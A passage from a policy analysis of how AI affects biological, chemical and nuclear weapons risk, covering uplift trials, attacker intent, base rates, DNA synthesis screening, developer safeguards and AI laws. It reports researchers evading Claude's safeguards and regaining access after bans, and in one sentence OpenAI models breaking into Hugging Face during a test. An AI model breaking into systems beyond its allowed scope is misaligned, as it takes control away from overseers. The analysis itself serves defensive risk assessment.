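Automation could remove the need for physical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on laboratory-automation tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. The test used harmless organisms in a simulation, which leaves out much of what goes wrong at a real bench. An attacker would also have to buy the automated equipment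 or get past whoever runs it. Automation therefore makes access to equipment the obstacle instead of skill, and governments and companies can do something about access.

The evidence is consistent with tacit knowledge being a barrier that delays people, and with AI lowering that barrier unevenly. Forecasts will understate later risk if they treat the barrier as permanent, and overstate today's risk if they assume it has already gone.

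### Do trials understate or overstate real use?

Many features of Active Site's trial made success more likely than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and a relatively simple virus. They did each task separately, without having to combine the steps into one project, and they didn't have to hide anything. Other features made success less likely. The sessions totalled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and people paid by the hour may be less motivated than someone committed to a cause.

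These features mainly affect how many people succeed, with or without AI. Their effect on uplift is harder to judge. The trial blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post. Outside the trial, someone without AI could ask other people for help, so the restriction may have made AI look more useful than it is. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might also help. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells, which is evidence against more practice making a large difference but does not rule it out.

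A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect. For a forecast made now, the strongest reason to suspect an underestimate is the trial's age, since four new leading models came out while it was running. The same author proposes repeating such trials about every six months and argues that money is not the main obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions, but it took a team of four more than a year. The proposal works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards when the results arrive, which is impossible for open-weight models.

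No comparable evidence exists for chemical weapons. Results from biology trials would be a poor substitute, because the practical difficulties differ. Active Site names chemical synthesis as a skill that future trials could cover. Laboratory skill is not the main obstacle to nuclear and radiological weapons, so trials of this kind would reveal little about them.

### The missing evidence on experts

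Published trials with trained biologists have graded written work. In one that Anthropic reported in 2026, PhD-level biologists with AI earned 64% of the available marks for their plans, against 37% for those with the internet alone, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This 1.7-fold gain is much smaller than the fourfold gain among novices in the computer-based study. In percentage points, however, the experts gained more, at 27 points against about 12. The tasks differ, so this comparison is only an indication, but multipliers will always make experts' gains look small, because someone who starts at 37% cannot improve fourfold.

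Experts will probably benefit first, because they know what to ask and can spot wrong answers that sound confident. In OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine laboratory procedure, a biosecurity company tested them, and the model used the results to improve the procedure over several rounds. This shows that AI can be useful in a competent laboratory, but the exercise had no comparison group to measure how much it adds. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses a report that Anthropic published in September on five cases outside trials in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work. These cases show that trained people do turn to AI for sensitive research, but not whether it made them more capable.

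METR's post explains that trials with experts are harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and sensitive work needs closer supervision. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. A crossover design would help with this variation by comparing each expert's performance on one task with AI to their own performance on a matched task without it. Zhang and colleagues already used a version of this design with their ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds.

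No laboratory trial has tested Righetti's assumption that AI would double the success of people with biology PhDs, who account for most of today's risk in his model. If AI doubled these experts' success without helping novices, the annual risk in his model would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%, but a trial of novices like Active Site's would detect no change.

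## Whether capable people attempt attacks

Researchers can use trials to estimate how many people could make a weapon, but not how many would try, so the attempt rates in Righetti's model are based on judgement.

A capable person also has to want mass casualties, prefer a weapon of mass destruction to simpler weapons, organise the work, persist when it fails and stay hidden throughout. If each of these five conditions held for one capable person in ten, independently of the others, one in 100,000 would make a serious attempt. The true share would be higher, because the conditions probably aren't independent. Someone who badly wants mass casualties, for example, is more likely to persist. Some people who have used biological weapons did not want mass casualties. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with bacteria, which made many people ill but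 killed nobody.

AI might make attacks easier to organise and hide. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, points out that about one in a thousand designed proteins worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025, so a small team can now make progress that once took far more people. Small teams are easier to hide because fewer people can give the project away. If each member has a 5% chance of doing so (an invented figure), a team of 20 has a 36% chance of staying secret, and a team of three has an 86% chance. Kaelber adds that attackers would still need access to the biology supply chain.

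### "An accelerator, not an equaliser"

Bajema and Zarka make the fullest recent argument that intent matters more than capability, in a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. They spent a year interviewing experts, running a workshop and conducting a survey of about 150 questions, with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Most core questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons.

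Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to speed up work for people who already have expertise and resources, but not to bring novices up to their level. Bajema and Zarka are less clear about which skilled actors gain most. They point to states with strong technical resources in their chapter on intent, but to mid-level actors, such as scientists who know nothing about weapons, in their analysis of biological and chemical trends. This matters for forecasts because there are far more such scientists than state programmes.

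The two researchers argue that information about causing biological harm has been getting easier to find for three decades, yet few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. Terrorists usually stick to methods they know. Conventional weapons are easier to get and use, and their effects are easier to control. Most of the experts interviewed thought that AI does not change most actors' decisions about whether to develop or use biological weapons. The study suggests that a faked chemical attack could have more impact than a real one, so AI might even lead groups that mainly want panic to fake some attacks instead of making a weapon.

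This fits the history, but the study did not measure intent. The survey covered how AI would affect the stages of weapons development. The claims about motives come from interviews, and the study gives no probabilities or count of how many interviewees agreed. Bajema and Zarka chose people who advise or support governments, and most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, so they may share assumptions. "Few would try" could also mean one person in a million or one in a billion, and the risk differs a thousandfold between the two.

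### Whether intent grows with feasibility

People's intentions depend partly on what they think they can do. Suppose a group values a successful WMD attack 20 times as much as a successful bombing, and expects a bombing to succeed half the time. If a successful bombing is worth 1, attempting one has an expected value of 0.5. Attempting a WMD attack has an expected value of 0.2 if the group thinks it has a 1% chance of success, 0.4 at 2% and 0.6 at 3%. The group would therefore choose the bombing at 1% or 2%, but the WMD attack at 3%. Before the group changed its choice, anyone studying its behaviour would have concluded that it had no interest in WMD.

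A group acts on its own estimate of its chance of success, which may be wrong. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were easy to make. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the two men started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

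If public worry helped to start that programme, even false claims that AI makes biological weapons easy to develop could prompt attempts. The message is good evidence that perceived feasibility can influence intent, but it comes from one group and doesn't show how often this happens. Righetti guesses at the size of the effect by doubling the attempt rate for people without biology PhDs.

### Al-Qaeda's interrupted programmes

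Attacks may also be rare because governments stopped people who intended to carry them out. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that this is why al-Qaeda never carried out a WMD attack on the United States. Before 2001 the group recruited trained scientists and built laboratories in Afghanistan, and the American invasion cut the work short. Later, police and intelligence services broke up several plots in Europe and the Middle East. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, credits American intelligence agencies above all for the absence of attacks.

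Morell has a stake in that explanation, and the interruption of the work does not show that the group would have succeeded. Experts also disagree about how far the group had got. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda bought uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million and that a test found it genuine, whereas Bergen thinks the group very likely bought radioactive waste. While its scientists were at work, al-Qaeda used hijacked aircraft to carry out its deadliest attack, as Bajema and Zarka's argument about conventional weapons would predict.

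Both explanations can be partly right, but they lead to different forecasts. Weaker counterterrorism would change little if few people ever wanted such attacks, but if disruption kept the number of attacks down, then risk could already be rising for reasons unrelated to AI. Harmouch cites a 2024 United Nations report of up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in Afghanistan and a 2023 statement by the US director of national intelligence that American intelligence collection there had "definitely degraded".

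Al-Qaeda's leaders still write about weapons of mass destruction. In a book published in 2022, a late deputy leader urged followers to place talented young people in leading universities and to build private laboratories. But Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that having such weapons would deter its enemies, and that whether the group used them would depend on what those enemies did. A forecaster should not count every statement of interest as a plan to attack.

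### Fifty years without an event

The public record of the past fifty years contains no epidemic of the kind Righetti models, in which a lone attacker or tiny group causes more than 10,000 deaths. This absence would be unsurprising under very different levels of risk. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of no such epidemic in fifty years is (1 − yearly risk)⁵⁰.

| Yearly risk | Chance of fifty years without an event |
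|---|---|
| 0.02% (low end of Righetti's baseline interval) | 99% |
| 0.15% (Righetti's median) | 93% |
| 1.4% (high end) | 49% |
| 5.8% | 5% |

The risks at the two ends of Righetti's interval differ seventyfold, but a record with no cases is only about twice as likely at the low end as at the high end. Someone who found the two figures equally credible before seeing the record should now give the low one about a two-thirds chance.

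The last row gives the 95% upper bound. If the yearly risk were 5.8%, there would be only a 5% chance of fifty years without an event, so the record is evidence against risks higher than that. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 6%. Even a risk of zero would fit the record, so the bound is not an estimate of the risk.

A forecaster needs a starting assumption to estimate risk from an empty record. Starting with every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an average of 1 in 52, or 1.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to values near 0% and 100% and leads to 1.0%. Both estimates are several times Righetti's median, and because the record is the same, the gap comes from the starting assumptions.

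Forecasters could learn more from failed attempts, because there should be many more of them. Righetti's rates imply two to three attempts a year, or 100 to 150 in fifty years. If every attempt became known, a record of no attempts would rule those rates out. But if only one in a hundred did, the chance of seeing none in fifty years would be between 22% and 37%. The conclusion depends on how many attempts stay secret, which is unknown.

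The period since AI chatbots became common is even less informative. Transformer attributes part of the disagreement among experts to the fact that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. But even if AI had passed Righetti's thresholds when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, raising the yearly risk to 1.0%, the chance of four years without an epidemic would be 96%, compared with 99.4% at the baseline risk.

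This problem is specific to rare, severe events. Armed groups have used crude chemical weapons dozens of times, so a forecaster can estimate the rate of such attacks from past cases. That estimate is still uncertain because future attackers may not resemble past ones.

### Attackers who choose and adapt

All of these calculations treat attacks as chance events. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk in a similar way. Dozens of experts gave probabilities for each step of an attack, including the terrorists' choice of agent and target. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, and questioned how the department had modelled terrorists' behaviour. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*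 (2008), Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who sat on the council's committee, object that the model treated a terrorist's decision as a chance event, like an earthquake or a reactor failure.

Their example is the attacks of September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the attack seem insignificant. This example is weaker than it looks, because any single detailed scenario has a small probability, and a model that adds up all the scenarios can still produce a large total. The more serious problem is that attackers respond to defences, so the probabilities change once a government acts on them.

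Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker choosing between two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend its budget on one plan, cutting that plan's death toll to 100,000, or split it and cut both tolls to 200,000 each. An analyst who expects the attacker to pick the likelier plan would spend everything on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A when it would not, defending only B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The analyst's probabilities were correct given what the analyst knew, but the attacker acted on better information.

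Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, the attackers include an elite group and an ordinary one:

| Successful attacks | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds more often with plan B. Plan A has a far higher success rate in the bottom row only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who saw only the totals would strengthen defences against A, which would push attackers towards B and roughly double their success rate. Records of biological and chemical plots have the same weakness, since they reflect who tried as well as how hard the weapon was to make.

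Published estimates can also influence attackers. Brown and Cox describe one attacker who makes the defender's ranking wrong by avoiding whatever it lists as most likely, and another who makes it right by picking whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed. Both effects occur regardless of how the experts arrived at the ranking. Al-Zawahiri's message is a real example close to the second case.

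Ezell and colleagues argued in 2010 that a probability expresses what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or an earthquake. On this view, intelligence analysts can allow for what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack. Brown and Cox replied that such estimates may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. They recommend choosing defences that do tolerably well across all the attack probabilities consistent with the evidence. In the two-plan case, that means splitting the budget, since no attack would then kill more than 200,000 people.

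The council's committee proposed models that work out the attacker's best choice from the attacker's goals and options, so analysts don't have to guess its probability. In one model, the defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and responds, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is available. Department of Homeland Security officials welcomed the review in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, but Parnell and colleagues write that the department's changes for its 2008 assessment did not meet the committee's objections. The proposed models require the attacker's goals to be known, so they suit an organisation that publishes its aims better than an unknown lone attacker.

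For AI forecasts, the objection matters most when a government is deciding which routes to defend, and less when it is estimating an overall attempt rate. A murder rate can describe a city quite well even though every murderer makes a choice, and an attempt rate for millions of people can work the same way. But the rate may become inaccurate once AI changes what those people know, and more knowledge does not necessarily mean more attacks. If the attacker in the two-plan example could test both plans beforehand, there would be a 28% chance that the attacker would find neither worked and not attack. Similarly, an AI system that accurately explained why a plot would fail might deter some people.

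### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

AI companies can see some of what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) details the five cases mentioned earlier, in which scientists used Claude for sensitive biological research. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no other private company had published such evidence from its own platform.

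| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Safeguards blocked a funding application; Claude later helped edit research papers |
| Adapting an animal virus to mammals | Safeguards confined the researcher to weak models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| How a family of viruses evades immunity, at a state-associated laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole funding application in about an hour |
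| Cataloguing and redesigning animal toxins, with state support | Safeguards did little to impede the work |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Safeguards did little to impede the work |

None of the five projects is a known attempt at an attack. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. All five could serve medicine or the study of disease. In the last case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports, which looks suspicious, but scientists also withhold details for ordinary reasons.

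The users also hid their locations. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in those countries, so a scientist there with peaceful aims would have had to do the same to use it. Concealment is therefore much weaker evidence of hostile intent than it would be where Claude is available.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors disguise their aims and that people who openly state malicious aims are usually amateurs. This is plausible, but it makes intent very hard to establish from conversations, because scientists in a weapons programme could pass their questions off as vaccine research.

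Forecasters can't estimate an attempt rate from these cases either, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. To turn such findings into a rate, forecasters would need to know how many users Anthropic examined, how many cases it missed, and how many people used another company's model or an open-weight one.

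The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and called the findings "chilling". The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify the findings. The public cannot, since Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, although it shared findings from the first case with government authorities and other AI companies. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers persistently get round its controls to do research with possible military uses, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat. In the first case, the operator regained access within days after Anthropic banned the accounts.

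The same report describes six cases involving conventional weapons, where the purpose was often much plainer. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets, test-fired a rocket, and returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. These cases support the view that people who want weapons prefer conventional ones, but only weakly, because missile software is easier to recognise as weapons work than research on a virus.

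### States

A state can run a weapons programme for decades without using the weapon, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance that a programme exists separately from the chance of an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons programmes since 1975, yet the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, secretly ran a large one called Biopreparat. Anthropic notes that Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The intent lay with the leadership, so a survey of the scientists' motives would have missed it. The same could be true of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases.

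States can keep specialists on a project for years, train AI models on secret data, and work without hiding from their own police. Bajema and Zarka expect these advantages to help states benefit from AI, but see obstacles inside governments, where AI experts and weapons scientists seldom work in the same teams. They also report that state interest in biological weapons has moved from battlefield use towards covert, targeted operations that a government can deny. A risk model that counts only mass-casualty epidemics would miss most such operations.

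The gap between capability and use is even wider for nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, although several have had large arsenals for most of that time. Those 81 years without use give a 95% upper bound of about 3.6% on the annual probability of use, which again rules out little. Almost all of that record also predates the use of AI in early warning and targeting systems.

An average attempt rate makes little sense for states, because there are fewer than 200 of them and their leaders' decisions depend on particular rivals and crises. Intelligence agencies already follow the most likely candidates individually, so forecasters can estimate the chance of a weapons programme in each country, and then the chance that the country would use the weapons.

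## How well laws and safeguards work

A capable person who wants to carry out an attack may still fail because an AI company refuses to help or a supplier refuses to sell. Forecasters who only describe governance as "strong" or "weak" leave readers to guess how often this happens. They can be more precise by estimating five parts separately.

| Part | What the forecaster estimates |
|---|---|
| Adoption | The chance that a government or company adopts the measure |
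| Durability | The chance that it is still in force in the forecast year |
| Coverage | The share of attempts that would run into it |
| Compliance | The share of those cases in which people follow the rule |
| Effectiveness | The share of misuse it stops when people follow it |

Multiplying adoption by durability gives the chance that the measure is in force. Multiplying coverage, compliance and effectiveness gives the share of attempts it blocks while in force. Small weaknesses compound. For example, a measure with a 10% chance each year of being repealed or neglected has only a 66% chance of surviving four years.

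### When blocked attackers try something else

Suppose a rule covers 80% of misuse attempts, everyone subject to it complies, and it stops 90% of the attempts it covers. It then blocks 72% of all attempts and misses 28%. Some of the people it blocks will look for another way to get what they need, which is called displacement. If half of them succeed, that adds 36% to the 28%, so 64% of attempts still get past this obstacle. The rule stops only 36% of all attempts, even though it blocks 90% of those it covers.

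| Share of blocked attempts that succeed by another route | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| A quarter | 46% |
| Half | 64% |
| Three quarters | 82% |

Making this rule perfectly effective would lower the remaining share only from 64% to 60%. Closing off enough other routes to halve displacement would lower it to 46%. A forecaster can therefore learn little about a single measure's value from its test results without also knowing what blocked attackers do next.

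Safeguards can reduce harm even when they only push attackers to other weapons. Someone who gives up on a biological weapon and builds a bomb may still kill people, but usually far fewer. Forecasters of WMD risk can count this switch as a success, but those forecasting all terrorist deaths can count only the reduction in deaths.

### Nucleic acid synthesis screening

The numbers in this example resemble real targets for screening by companies that make DNA and RNA to order. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% to correctly identify dangerous orders in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Without that uncertainty, attackers could go straight to the other 20%, and a rule that covered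 80% of suppliers might cover hardly any attempts.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, or about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. These suppliers probably receive more than 10% of orders, since the major companies commonly screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the United States makes 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers.

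That estimate assumes a rule for the whole American market, but the policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 covers only recipients of federal life-science funding. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and report flagged orders. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. Compliance should therefore be better than under the previous system, in which suppliers largely attested to their own compliance.

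Coverage is the weaker part of the policy. It leaves out research without federal funding, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates is about a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States. It also leaves out private individuals, including most of the lone attackers in Righetti's model, unless a supplier chooses to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, although many older ones are already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for its part.

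The history of American screening rules also gives reason to doubt that they will last. The White House released the previous framework in April 2024, and its first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. A future administration can likewise revise the replacement, which arrived 15 months late and will not apply in full until October 2027.

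A law would last longer and could cover everyone. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, backed by audits and tests. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter*, and some large suppliers also support legislation. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. But these are orders, reports, letters and bills, with no federal statutes among them, so the count is better evidence of interest than of a high chance that a screening law will pass.

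Other governments are at different stages:

| Place | Status in the 2026 reviews | Who would have to screen |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers in the EU market, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Published guidance | Nobody, since compliance is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its other provisions | Private suppliers |
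| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some major suppliers have joined an industry screening scheme |

The amount of misuse that screening stops is harder to establish. Tests of suppliers are better evidence than the lack of attacks, and some of the results are discouraging. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which most suppliers, including most members of the main industry screening scheme, filled orders that they should have stopped. The 90% in Sentinel Bio's plan is therefore a goal and should not be used in a forecast for 2026. If effectiveness were 30% (an invented figure), coverage were 80% and half of the blocked attempts were displaced, 88% of attempts would remain. Monrad and colleagues are working on improvements but accept that technical advances could leave screening less robust than they had hoped.

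### Developers' safeguards

Outsiders can test an AI model's safeguards repeatedly, so the evidence about safeguards is better than the evidence about laws. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Protection still varies across companies, according to the British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

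How much a fortyfold increase in time reduces misuse depends on how many people give up as the work gets longer. If half gave up each time the required time doubled, a fortyfold increase would leave one person in 40. If only a tenth gave up at each doubling, 57% would remain. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for people seeking weapons. The institute's testers may also be much faster than most attackers, or slower than an attacker who learns from somebody else's success.

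Evidence from real use, such as Anthropic's five cases, is mixed. It can't show how often safeguards succeed, because a company can't count misuse it doesn't notice.

These safeguards also cover only models whose developers control access. Anyone can download many of the specialised biological models, but their developers can leave hazardous data out of the training. The AI Security Institute tested this in October 2026 on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable. A forecaster who considered only its effectiveness would overstate what the measure achieves over several years.

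Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, considers open biological tools and data more worrying than those drug companies keep private. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Guerra proposes tiered access, which would give legitimate scientists the most sensitive data. Restrictions may slow useful research, so how much they eventually cover depends partly on how much of a slowdown governments and universities will accept.

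### Why published safety frameworks are weak evidence

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. A detailed framework does not guarantee that a company's safeguards work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

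These scores are based on what companies promised, not on how much misuse they stop. The researchers warn that practice may differ from the documents, so a company with a poor framework might have good safeguards, or the reverse.

The wording is a bigger problem for forecasters. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. Such promises are compatible with almost any decision, so they barely help predict what a company will do when a safeguard would be expensive. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification.

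A company's framework is still some evidence, because it shows that the company has thought about the risk and gives employees and journalists a standard to hold it to. Repeated outside tests of the company's safeguards are stronger evidence, as are decisions in which it gave something up to keep a promise.

### Laws on frontier AI

Laws have begun to turn these voluntary promises into duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them so vague that nobody can show they were broken.

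The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to send the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so it covers most of the leading commercial models.

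Compliance is harder to estimate. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Some duties still need interpretation, and in October the Commission published DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) to clarify how companies should divide responsibility for managing risk.

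Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (第一财经, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. After four months of enforcement, nobody can say how much misuse the Act has prevented, so forecasters can be confident about its adoption and broad coverage but have to guess its effect.

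Forecasters should not simply add the effect of a law on frontier AI to the effect of developers' safeguards, because such a law reduces misuse mainly by making companies adopt, test and maintain safeguards. A forecast that assumes these safeguards work well already includes much of what the law could achieve.

In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. New members want stricter AI rules, but the president, whose administration prefers light regulation, could veto any bill (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Some Republicans are also interested. LaCasse reported in September that Klobuchar was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

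A federal law might not add to existing protection. A bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed something similar, SB 53 might lose its force before anyone learned whether it worked. Forecasters should therefore estimate the probability of combinations of federal and state law, since a federal law can override state ones.

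### Nuclear and chemical export controls

Export controls are much older than AI safeguards and restrict goods rather than advice. Governments coordinate them through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, for chemical and biological goods, the Australia Group. Members agree on lists of sensitive items, and each government then decides on licences under its own laws. Coverage therefore depends on which countries belong, what the lists include and how carefully each country checks.

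Export controls did not stop the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose network sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before it was exposed in 2004. This way around the controls was slow and expensive, however, and Libya gave up its programme without building a weapon. Only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states since then. Export controls probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but so did alliances, treaties, inspections and the cost of a programme, and researchers cannot separate these effects with only one history to study.

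AI affects the control of nuclear weapons less than that of chemical weapons, because restrictions on fissile material remain useful even if safeguards on AI fail. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, so controlling all of them is impractical. Mehta and Hopkins observe that export controls have historically relied on lists of controlled items, which can fall behind technology. Hersman and Nelson warn that AI could help people evade export controls and hide what they are doing, but they do not estimate how often this would work.

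How often AI models refuse questions matters much less for nuclear and radiological risk than the chance that an actor obtains the material. Both matter for chemical risk, but there is less evidence about either than there is for biological risk.

### How open-weight releases turn prevention into delay

People can avoid a company's refusals, monitoring and bans by switching to an equally capable open-weight model once somebody releases one. In the earlier example, such a release might raise displacement from 50% to 95%, which would raise the share of attempts remaining from 64% to 96% even though the original safeguard works as well as before.

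Its main achievement is then the delay it caused. In Righetti's model, crossing both AI thresholds adds 0.85 percentage points to the annual risk, so safeguards that keep that capability from every attacker for a year avoid that much risk. Any further benefit depends on how people use the year. Suppose a new defence takes four years to build and halves the added risk from then on. The table sums the yearly added risk over ten years.

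| Case | Added risk over ten years, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No delay, defence ready after four years | 5.95 |
| One-year delay, defence ready after four years | 5.10 |
| One-year delay, but work on the defence also starts a year late | 5.53 |

The delay reduces the risk by 0.85 points if the government starts work at once, but by only half as much if it treats the delay as a reason to wait. Once the defence is ready, each further year of delay avoids half as much risk as before.

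RAND's August 2026 report proposes nine layers of defence against very large biological attacks, the hardest of which would take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so safeguards on closed models are unlikely to provide enough time to build the slowest defences unless developers of open-weight models also hold back dangerous capabilities. RAND adds that several of the nine layers would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

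### Why layers add less than they seem to

If one measure lets 64% of attempts through, two such measures let 41% through (64% of 64%) only if attackers who get past one are no more or less likely to get past the other. Suppose instead that 40% of attackers are skilled enough to get past any measure, and that each measure stops 60% of the rest. One measure still lets 64% of attempts through, but two let 50% through.

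RAND's analysis suggests that which safeguards work depends on the attacker. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker with little training, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Combining safeguards helps most when each works against a different kind of attacker, for example if one restricts what novices can buy and another makes a government fear being discovered.

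Because of the same differences, a measure that removes little of the risk today could remove a larger share as AI improves. Suppose screening stops 36% of attempts by people without biology PhDs and none by people with them. In Righetti's model, people with PhDs account for most of today's risk but little of the risk that AI adds. With the model's central values, screening would therefore cut the risk by about 9% today and by about 29% after AI crosses both thresholds.

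### Forecasting with and without a measure

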